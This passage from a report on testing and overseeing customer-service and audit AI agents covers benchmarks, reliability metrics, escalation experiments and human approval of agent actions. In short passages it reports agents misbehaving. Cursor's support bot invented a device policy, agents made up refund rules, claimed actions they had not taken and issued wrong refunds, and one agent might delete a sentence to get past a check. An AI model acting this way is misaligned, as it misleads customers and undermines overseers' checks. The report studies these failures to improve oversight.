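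Between 64% and 68% of the blocks were unnecessary. In the runs with only code rules, half of the unnecessary blocks came from a rule that rejected any status claim the designers had not defined a check for. Overall, the blocks did not measurably reduce the agents' success, because the agents could revise each entry twice. But in one run, the safeguards wrongly blocked a summary four times and the agent never saved it. For two of the agents, Eminovic and colleagues also tried a more capable checking model, which blocked about half as many actions but did not reduce serious errors.

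These rates do not apply to refunds, but the same problem could arise there. If a check rejects a late refund because the customer has no proof of a hospital stay, the agent might remove the hospital stay from its proposal and propose the same refund as a gesture of goodwill. A revised proposal should therefore go through every check again, and the checker should receive the earlier version and the objection to it.

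The number of attempts also needs a limit. In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), an agent that has used up its attempts stops and reports which level of checking rejected its work. A customer-service workflow can then pass the case to an employee with both versions of the proposal, so the employee can see whether the agent corrected the mistake or only removed the sentence that caused the block.

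## Testing a customer-service agent before release

A company should test the complete system before customers use it, because some failures occur only when the agent and its checks run together. For example, an agent can get a mistake past a check by deleting one sentence. Most tests of the complete system are simulations in which another language model plays the customer.

### How a simulated test works

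Suppose the shop wants to test its agent on the broken coffee machine. A tester writes private instructions for a model playing the customer, giving her name and order number and explaining that the tank is cracked and she wants her £240 back. The agent gets the refund policy and its usual tools, which for the test work on a database of invented orders. The two models then exchange messages until the one playing the customer signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a maximum length.

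Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The shop requires a person to approve refunds above £100, so the correct final state contains a refund waiting for approval and no payment. An agent fails if it pays the £240, or if it promises the refund but never records the request. The program resets the database before the next run.

This kind of grading takes few resources and gives consistent results, but it misses anything that doesn't change the database. If a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, an agent can refuse by quoting the real rule or by making one up. It passes either way because the database stays the same.

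### τ-bench and its successors

Sierra released the best-known test of this kind, τ-bench, in June 2024, with 50 tasks for an airline and 115 for an online shop. Sierra's τ²-bench followed a year later and added a telecoms helpdesk, where the agent has to guide customers through steps they must carry out themselves. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, from March 2026, added a set of spoken conversations and a bank with 698 internal documents.

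In the banking tasks, the agent must find the right policy among the documents, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. For a disputed card payment, it may have to freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. When Sierra released the test, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. It completed 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so better search would have solved only a small part of the problem.

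The best scores have since doubled. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. In September 2026, the company replaced the banking test in its overall index with 657 business workflows that the software company Zapier keeps private, according to the newsletter The Code.

Keeping the test tasks private makes it harder for developers to fit an agent to them, whether deliberately or by accident. In December 2025, Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard dropped all results for one agent because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

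Agents do worse in spoken conversations than in written ones. Sierra found that voice agents from three providers completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean sound and no interruptions, but 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. Text agents that reason before they answer completed about 85%. Many calls failed at the identity check, where one misheard letter in a name or email address can block every later step. A company that tests its agent only in writing will probably overestimate how well it will do on the phone.

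### Errors in the answer key

An agent can also score low because the test is wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every τ-bench task while testing their own verifier. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In other tasks, the simulated customer's instructions were to pay with "the credit card", but there were two on file and the answer key accepted only one.

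Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. Correcting the faults also changed which model scored highest.

| | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 ranked last on the original tasks and first on the corrected version. The differences on the original tasks were small enough to be partly due to chance, but a company that relied on them would have chosen Claude Sonnet 4, which scored about 7 points lower than GPT-5 on the corrected version.

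Researchers at Princeton now leave out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because they are faulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits Cuadron and colleagues with finding the faults. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard in Princeton's *Benchmark* is 58.8% for all 50 tasks, and Princeton reports a highest accuracy of 83.1% for the 26 sound tasks. If both sets of results cover the same agents, the agent that scored 83.1% got credit for at most a third of the faulty tasks.

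Sierra made many corrections in τ³-bench, so scores from before and after them are not comparable. A company that writes its own tests will make similar mistakes. It can catch some of them by having two employees work out the correct final state separately, and by having someone read each failed conversation before blaming the agent. A test can also be wrong because it accepts only one of several correct outcomes. One airline task accepted only a booking with no checked bags, although the policy also allowed one with three free checked bags.

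### Grading the actions and the conversation

Testers can catch errors that a single comparison can miss by adding requirements for the agent's actions and replies. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this for 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel and customer support. Each task has its own requirements, which can cover the tool calls, their details and order, the content of the reply, the final records and things the agent must not do. The agent passes a task only if it meets all the requirements.

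In one run, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 order. The reply, the actions and their sequence all met the requirements, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Of roughly 6,400 runs with a graded reply, 650 had a passing reply but failed overall.

The 16 systems, which did not include the newest flagship models, passed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. Each system attempted each task only once, and the top eight scored within three percentage points of each other, so their exact order means little. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and cost about $16 for the whole test, while Claude Opus 5 came second and cost $191.

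Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56%. The best system there, Muse Glimmer 30B, passed 68% of those tasks but ranked only 12th overall. A company should therefore choose a model by its results on the company's own type of work. It should also measure whether an agent obeys prohibitions separately from whether it completes the task, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents obeyed all of the prohibitions in 91% of runs but met every requirement in only 67%.

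Code can't check whether an explanation was clear or a transfer to staff was appropriate, so many testers use a model as a judge. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They extracted recurring procedures from about 350,000 real customer-service transcripts, kept the 80 that experts approved and created 500 simulated conversations from them. They tested 17 models on these conversations and had five models judge the results. GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and one of the judges.

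GPT-5.4 passed 90.6% of the conversations when graded by a program that mainly checked whether the agent had called the required tools and finished. Five judges also considered whether it had followed the procedure and whether it had claimed to do things it had not done, and their pass rates ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%. A company that required a pass rate of 50% would have released the agent based on two of the judges' scores and rejected it based on the other three.

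Laskar and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.52. Two judges that each pass half of the conversations would get this value if they agreed on about 76% of them. All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, so the judges were more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether an agent was good enough.

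Even if the judges agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong, because different models make some of the same mistakes. Before using a judge to decide on a release, a company should have staff grade a sample of the test conversations and pick the judge whose verdicts best match theirs.

The choice of conversations can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a set of 703 conversations about online orders, loans and telecoms. A conversation scores zero if the agent skips a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly. The table shows the average scores for GPT-4o with two designs.

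| | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer lacks a required detail | 0.31 | 0.53 |

This seems to contradict the experiment by Dennis and colleagues, in which agents did better with the whole procedure in the prompt. But in JourneyBench, fixed conditions selected the next step, whereas Dennis and colleagues left that choice to a model. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may handle a long procedure better. The first row matters most to testers, because a test with only smooth conversations would have shown no difference between the designs. Testers should make some tools fail and leave some customers without their order number.

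### Success on every attempt

Because an agent's output varies, one successful run doesn't mean that the next customer with the same request will get the same result. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate is

**pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)**

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

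Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task. Both runs succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. For k = 4, it is 15/70, or 21%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56% for k = 2, which is slightly too high because it also counts each successful run paired with itself. The tester calculates pass^k for each task and then averages the results.

Many benchmarks instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the best, but a customer who is wrongly refused doesn't benefit if another attempt would have succeeded.

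Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every task has a pass^4 of 41%. An agent that always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass^4 of 80%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the company can identify the tasks it fails and give them to staff.

The best system in CRM-Agent-Bench was closer to the second agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 85.5% of tasks on average over three rounds and 78.2% in all three. If its failures had been equally likely on every task, it would have passed only about 63% in all three. Its results still varied between rounds. It passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 30 tasks had different results in the two rounds.

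An agent may also succeed with one wording of a request and fail with another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 groups of four similar questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But on average, they had only an estimated 86% chance of answering all four versions correctly four times in a row.

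Small differences between models also grew on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any wrong answer had errors on only one of the four versions, so a tester who uses one wording per request would often miss the wording that fails.

These were single questions rather than conversations with tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong, so the rates are not estimates for customer service. But pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason to test an agent separately on photographs of damaged goods.

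### How many tests show that failures are rare

For some actions, such as changing login details, a company needs evidence that failures are very rare. Suppose an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, that is about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For n tests without a failure, the upper bound is

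**1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

One failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. In the earlier example of changes to login details, an error rate 0.25 percentage points above the staff's cancelled the whole saving. Showing that an agent's error rate is below 0.25% would take about 1,200 tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent. If a company runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the agent passes every run, it has 300 successes from only 30 situations. If the agent either always passes or always fails a given scenario, the repeats add no information and the bound is about 10%, not 1%. The bound also doesn't hold if the company corrects the agent after each mistake and repeats the same tests until the agent passes them all, because the company has then fitted the agent to those tests. The company needs new tests for the final count.

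### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured more than whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. They divided reliability into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They then defined 12 measures and applied them to 15 models, using the 26 sound airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 research and office tasks.

| Dimension | What it means for a refund agent | How Rabanser and colleagues measured it |
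|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same request leads to the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | A new wording, a changed date format or a failed tool does not change the result | Five rewordings, altered data formats and random tool faults |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches how often it is right | The agent's own rating after each task |
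| Safety | Violations of the rules are rare and do little harm | A model's review of each run |

Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The models handled tool failures well but were often sensitive to rewording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might lead to different results.

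Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent gets the same result each time by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. One agent on Princeton's list had an accuracy of only 32% but a consistency of 0.69, while another had an accuracy of 78.5% and a consistency of 0.50.

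Predictability results matter to a company that wants uncertain cases to go to staff. A well-calibrated agent is right in, say, 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Calibration has improved in recent models. But an agent that states 80% confidence in every case can be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still won't show which cases it got wrong. The top agent on Princeton's list scored 0.93 for calibration but only 0.68 for telling successes from failures. The second score means that, given one successful and one failed run picked at random, the agent would be more confident about the successful one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

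The most common safety violations were wrong charges and refunds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes similar errors by older models, including a $200 refund for a delayed flight when the rules set the amount at $100. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time would score high even if it did severe harm in the other 1%.

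There are only 26 airline tasks, so one task changes a score by almost four percentage points. Each model also ran in only one agent design per benchmark. The individual measures are more useful to a company than the overall score, which weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. For example, a shop should care a great deal whether rewording a request changes the refund, but it might not care whether its agent looks up the order or the policy first.

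### What simulations miss

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming tool, found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. When one of them asked why, the company's support bot replied that a policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy, and the logouts came from a bug. Several users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and co-founder Michael Truell later apologised for the bot's answer.

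A test that compared databases would have passed this reply, because the bot changed no records. A judge with access to Cursor's real policies might have caught it, but only if a tester had thought of the question. The bug was new, so testers had little reason to write a scenario about it, and probably no document explained it.

Simulations are also unreliable when the company's documents are wrong. Suppose a shop's help page gives customers 30 days to return a product, but its current terms give them 14. If the tester used the help page to write the answer key, the agent will pass by giving the wrong answer. Testers can check how the agent handles faulty documents by deleting a rule or adding a page that contradicts another, then seeing whether the agent admits that it doesn't know. The agents that guessed which team handled audit logs would have failed this test.

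Simulated customers also behave differently from real ones. They usually have a clear goal and the facts they need, whereas a real customer may misremember the order date, send a blurred photograph or leave for an hour mid-conversation. Balaji and colleagues found that their simulated customers sometimes invented details or ended the conversation too early, which can make a good agent look bad.

A serious error that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 will probably not appear in 300 random tests, but a shop that handles 10,000 conversations a month can expect about ten such errors. Testers should therefore write extra scenarios for the situations that could do the most harm, even if they are rare, and report those results separately from the average.

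A company can reduce these gaps by running the agent on real incoming messages while staff continue to write the replies. The agent can read the current records but can't send or change anything, and staff compare its proposals with what they did. In such a test, Cursor's bot would have received the first questions about the logouts, but no customer would have seen its answers. The test works best for the first reply, because after that the customer is responding to the employee, not the agent.

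## Handing conversations to human staff

Even an agent that passes its tests will meet cases it cannot or should not finish. Escalation means passing such a case to a person. This can rescue the conversation only if the person takes over in time, knows what has already happened and isn't busy with someone else.

### When to escalate and what to pass on

Some conversations go to human staff because the agent can't solve the problem, and others because the customer is getting angry. A rule in the code may also require a handover, for example when a refund exceeds £100 or the customer asks for a human. The law may oblige the company to grant a request for a human. An employee watching the conversation may also decide to step in.

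*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that the system start the handover itself instead of waiting for a frustrated customer to ask several times. The system should also tell the customer that a person is taking over, and why. A high escalation rate doesn't prove that an agent is bad, since an agent that never escalates may be guessing.

The employee needs the transcript, a list of the actions the agent has taken and the question that still needs an answer. For the broken coffee machine, the question might be "The photo shows a scratch but no crack. Do we still refund £240?" Without the list of actions, the employee might refund a delivery charge that the agent has already refunded. The list should come from the tools' records, not from the agent's description of what it did.

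*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes what three products pass to human staff. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and stored details, Intercom's Fin can add a model-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of these handovers tests whether the employee has understood the case. A summary saves reading time, but the actions and the open question should have their own fields, as they should in notes passed between models.

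### A field experiment at Taobao

The best evidence on escalation comes from Taobao, the marketplace owned by Alibaba. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers that ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an agent that answered standardised questions, and they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, including chats from two earlier weeks in which people did all the work.

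| Effect of the agent | Chat duration | Rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contacts within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats suitable for the agent | −15% | −0.41 | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Other chats | −2% | +0.09 | +0.2 points, not significant |
| All chats | −3% | +0.06, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |

The agent saved time, but customers gave its chats lower ratings. It is less clear whether it solved fewer problems. The estimate for repeat contacts is compatible with no change and with a rise of about 5 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day. Only 6% of chats were suitable for the agent, so a small gain in the other 94% was enough to offset the loss.

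Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 supervised chats with similar ones that workers in the control group had handled from the start. They matched the chats on characteristics such as the topic, the worker's past performance and the tone of the customer's first message.

| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
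| Software detected frustration or distrust | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points, borderline |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |

(The paper's text gives larger savings and smaller delays, such as −64.6% for chats the agent finished alone, because it reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages.)

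Chats that human staff took over but failed to rescue explain only a small part of the fall in ratings. When each group of chats is weighted by its size, those that the agent finished alone account for about two thirds of the fall. Customers in these chats did not come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the way the agent communicated. A company that reviews only its escalated chats would miss most of this dissatisfaction.

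The comparison probably overstates the harm in chats with a frustration alert, because those chats had already gone badly, while the chats matched to them had only started in a similar way and may have gone well. It probably understates the harm in chats that the agent finished alone, which received much lower ratings even though they had gone smoothly enough to raise no alert.

### Why people rescued some chats and not others

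When the agent reached the limit of its abilities, a worker could often solve the problem. In one chat from the paper, a customer had paid 653 and got back only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that a service fee was missing from the refund and returned the rest.

Frustration alerts usually came later in the chat, after several useless exchanges. Workers also seemed to make less effort in these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical cases, and a language model rated them proactive in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. They showed about as much empathy as in other cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower effort to learned helplessness, a state in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure workers'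 expectations, and a difference of about one message is modest.

Workers who stepped in without waiting for an alert usually did so earlier, while customers were only moderately annoyed. Ratings still fell, but by less than after a frustration alert, and fewer customers seemed to come back. These workers may have done better partly because they chose chats they thought they could save. A company could test this by having its software raise the alert earlier in a random half of chats.

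The other chats probably improved because workers could concentrate on them. Workers with the agent had as many chats open as their colleagues, but they switched away from each of these chats less often and spent six fewer seconds away from it. Pay may also have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on these chats, while the paper describes pay for the supervised chats as depending only on their number.

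The percentages are a poor guide to how an agent built on a 2026 model would perform. Newer models can do much more, as the rising scores on Sierra's banking test suggest. A current agent would probably need technical help in far fewer than 44% of the same chats, and customers may like its style better. But a better model doesn't make it easier for an employee to calm a customer who is already furious, so the reasons for taking over early should still hold. Lu, one of the paper's authors, told Tuck School of Business that the systems are improving but are still far from able to fully automate customer service.

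### When the model only drafts replies

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had tested an assistant that wrote suggestions for staff and never spoke to customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 recently hired employees who handled complaints about orders. For four weeks, a random half saw a suggested diagnosis and solution for each problem. They could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

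Employees with the assistant identified problems 8% faster, finished chats 1% faster and received ratings 0.04 points higher. They used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and the estimated effect of using them was about four times as large as the effect of having the assistant available. Repeat contacts within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that employees with the assistant could still offer only the solutions that Alibaba's rules allowed.

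Ratings rose in an experiment where the model drafted replies for a person and fell in another where it talked to customers itself. Customers may prefer a person to lead the conversation, but the experiments used different systems on different chats, so they don't show whether that preference explains the results.

The assistant appeared to help weaker employees and harm the best ones. It raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of employees with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth, who also had slightly more customers come back. Ni and colleagues found signs that the best employees switched to other chats more often when they used the assistant, and then kept customers waiting.

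These differences may be exaggerated. People selected for unusually low ratings tend to do better the next month anyway, because some of them were unlucky. Yet the estimated effect is as large as the entire rise in ratings among low-rated employees with the assistant, so it attributes none of that rise to such a recovery.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

The Taobao workers both supervised the agent and handled their own chats. Wang and colleagues argue that specialists who only supervise might notice a customer's frustration sooner and step in more willingly. Specialists would be most useful where customers often get frustrated or where stepping in late has serious consequences. But they would spend all day with customers the agent had annoyed, which could exhaust them, and they might lose touch with ordinary customer problems. Lu suggests giving them extra training, incentives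 and recognition.

The case for mixed roles is that workers keep their skills and their other chats improve, as they did in the experiment. But a worker busy with another customer may step in too late. Better alerts could reduce this problem.

The experiment had no group of specialists, so their advantages are predicted, while the benefits of mixed roles were at least partly measured. A company without its own data should probably start with mixed roles and early alerts. If customers still wait too long for help, employees can take turns supervising for an hour or two without handling chats of their own.

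### Whether enough staff are free

Early alerts are useful only if someone can respond to them. The work that escalations create each hour is

**staff hours needed = agents × chats per agent × escalation rate × minutes per case ÷ 60**

Suppose a shop runs 10 copies of its agent, each handling 12 chats an hour. A quarter of the chats go to staff, who need 10 minutes for each, so the shop needs 10 × 12 × 0.25 × 10 ÷ 60 = 5 hours of staff time per hour. Seven employees who each spend 50 minutes an hour on cases provide 5.8 hours. That is just enough, although customers will sometimes wait because chats don't arrive evenly. If 65% of chats went to staff, as they did at Taobao, the shop would need 13 hours.

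Now suppose a warehouse fire delays thousands of parcels. The shop starts 10 more copies of the agent within minutes, but customers are angrier and the escalation rate rises to 40%. Escalated conversations now require 16 staff hours every hour, and the shop still has only 5.8 available. After three hours, about 180 customers are waiting for a person. Once the surge is over, the seven employees together have less than one spare staff hour every hour, so clearing the queue would take about 37 working hours.

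The shop therefore has to plan for the surge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists options that include adding reviewers and pausing low-priority agents, and it suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. The shop could also have the agent offer a callback at a fixed time, which is better than leaving an angry customer in a queue of unknown length.

Choosing the right cases to escalate can save as much time as adding staff. In their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues (not the Taobao researchers) cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's cases and 30% of the other's. At 10,000 cases a month, the difference is about 960 reviews.

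### How many errors people catch when they approve actions

Often an employee only approves an action, such as the £240 refund, instead of taking over the conversation. This takes less time but is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

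Four experiments published in 2026 measured how many bad actions or errors people stopped:

- For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved a coding agent's commands. In each session, one of the requests showed a clearly dangerous command.
- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent. A third of its programs had a hidden defect that the standard checks did not reveal.
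- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes did more than they had asked.
- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which were unsafe.

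| Experiment | How often bad cases came up | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | One task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | One in two | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | One in two | 76% |

People stopped the smallest share of bad cases in the task where bad cases were rarest. The tasks differed in other ways too, so rarity may not be the reason. Still, if only one refund in 20 is wrong, a shop shouldn't count on its employees to stop three quarters of the wrong ones.

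The 14% figure may be too low for employees who answer for their decisions, because Anthropic's testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It is more worrying that testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic's customers approve 97% of requests for single commands, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may pay more attention when a company asks them less often and about larger decisions.

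Letting people set rules in advance did not solve the problem. Some of Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then, when prompted, approved most of the actions that went beyond the request. The share of these actions they stopped was 20 percentage points lower than among participants who were asked about every action. Some of these actions may have been welcome, however, since going beyond a request is not always harmful.

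Giving people better information helped more. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which contains the individual invoices. An ordinary approval request shows nothing suspicious. Volunteers who saw such requests approved 55% of unsafe actions. The rate fell to 33% with a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24% with a sentence that spelled out the consequence and linked to the relevant steps. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance.

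With the extra information, the typical decision also took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers approved 86% of legitimate actions instead of 92%. If an agent proposed 1,000 refunds of $40 and 50 of them were wrong, the better display would, at these rates, stop about 15 more wrong refunds, worth about $600. But employees would spend almost five more hours on approvals and reject about 55 more valid refunds. If each wrong rejection cost more than $11, the shop would lose money even before paying for the extra time. If the 1,000 actions were instead changes to login details, where a mistake costs $2,000, the same display would prevent losses of about $31,000. Human approval is therefore better suited to a few actions where mistakes are expensive than to many small ones.

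A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the check worked. When participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A clearer display can make this worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 participants used a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and their confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

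None of these experiments involved employees approving refunds, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on reviewing AI output uses artificial tasks. A company should therefore test its own reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known bad cases to the approval queue and comparing how many of these cases reviewers catch under their normal workload and when they have enough time. If they catch far more with enough time, the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

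Reviewers also need to be skilled in the work they review. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. But people who only approve an agent's work get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation", because the people who must step in when a machine fails lose the experience they need for it. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that her skills were "getting rusty", though the experiments were too short to measure any loss of skill.

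A shop can limit the problem by sending a random 5% of refund requests straight to employees, who decide them without seeing the agent's proposal. This keeps employees in practice. If the agent also decides these requests without acting on them, the shop can compare the agent's error rate with the employees'. It needs this comparison to judge whether the agent is still worth using.

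## Using agents in audits and soft audits

An employee can usually settle a refund request by reading it. An audit covers a whole set of records, so its conclusion also depends on whether the agent had all of them and how it treated each item that looked wrong.

### An agent-run check from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether it paid any supplier invoices twice last year. Someone first has to define a double payment. Two payments with the same invoice number probably count, but two equal payments to a landlord a month apart are probably rent. If the company only asks the agent for "suspicious payments", the agent has to pick its own definition and may pick a different one next time.

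The agent then needs complete records. Code should compare the number and total value of the payments in the agent's file with the company's ledger. If the ledger has 48,000 payments and the file has 46,500, the check should stop until someone finds the missing 1,500.

An agent with access to all the files may still not look in the right one. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents audit tasks with the records of invented companies, and auditors then examined the agents' mistakes. Some agents read only the most obvious document. In one case, a schedule of shipments around the year end lacked the necessary details, and the agent concluded that they were unavailable, although the full shipping log contained them.

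For the test itself, code can find payments with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. A model is more useful for near matches, such as an invoice that staff entered once as "INV-0417" and once as "417 (resent)".

For each match, the agent collects evidence, such as both invoices, the bank statement and any credit note. It matters who produced the evidence, because a company that wants to hide a missing payment can change its own reports much more easily than a bank statement. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, some agents confirmed customers' payments with a report from the audited company instead of a bank statement.

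Someone then has to decide which matches are exceptions, meaning real breaches of the rule. For example, a credit note may show that a match is not a breach. If the evidence is missing, the agent should leave the item open, but Huang and colleagues found that agents tended not to do so. When a procedure covered transactions after the year end and the files contained none, agents documented work on the current year's transactions instead. The agent's form should therefore include "could not test" as a possible result.

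Finally, the agent documents the check. Huang and colleagues observed that agents wrote too much about how they had reached an answer and too little about what the evidence showed. A useful record includes the definition, the number of payments tested, the documents opened, and who decided each exception and why.

### Where a soft audit can stop

If the search for double payments is a soft audit, the agent only needs to flag possible cases. An employee then phones the supplier, and if the supplier confirms the second payment, the company asks for its money back. A false flag leads to one unnecessary phone call. A flag on an employee's expense claim needs more care, because the company should have evidence before it accuses anyone.

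In a statutory audit, a flag from a model only shows the auditor where to look. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, requires documentation that lets an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand which procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. A note that "the model found no problems" does not meet this requirement.

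The FRC gives two examples of how a firm might document its use of a tool. In both, the auditor notes in the audit file that the team used the tool and how the output affected the team's work, while the firm keeps the technical documentation centrally.

Language models have been better at flagging problems than at justifying the flags. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on financial statements with planted errors. The models identified errors well when they also had historical data, but struggled to explain the errors fully and relate them to accounting standards. Those models are now old, but Huang and colleagues found unclear documentation in 2026, which suggests that the problem persists.

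### What EY has launched and what it plans

In April 2026, EY (2026) announced that it was building a system of several agents into Canvas, the platform its auditors use worldwide. Canvas serves 130,000 staff on 160,000 audits and processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, but these figures don't measure the agents' work.

EY says the launch immediately puts AI into all phases of the audit, and it expects the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. An agent can support an activity without carrying it out, and EY says human judgement will remain fundamental.

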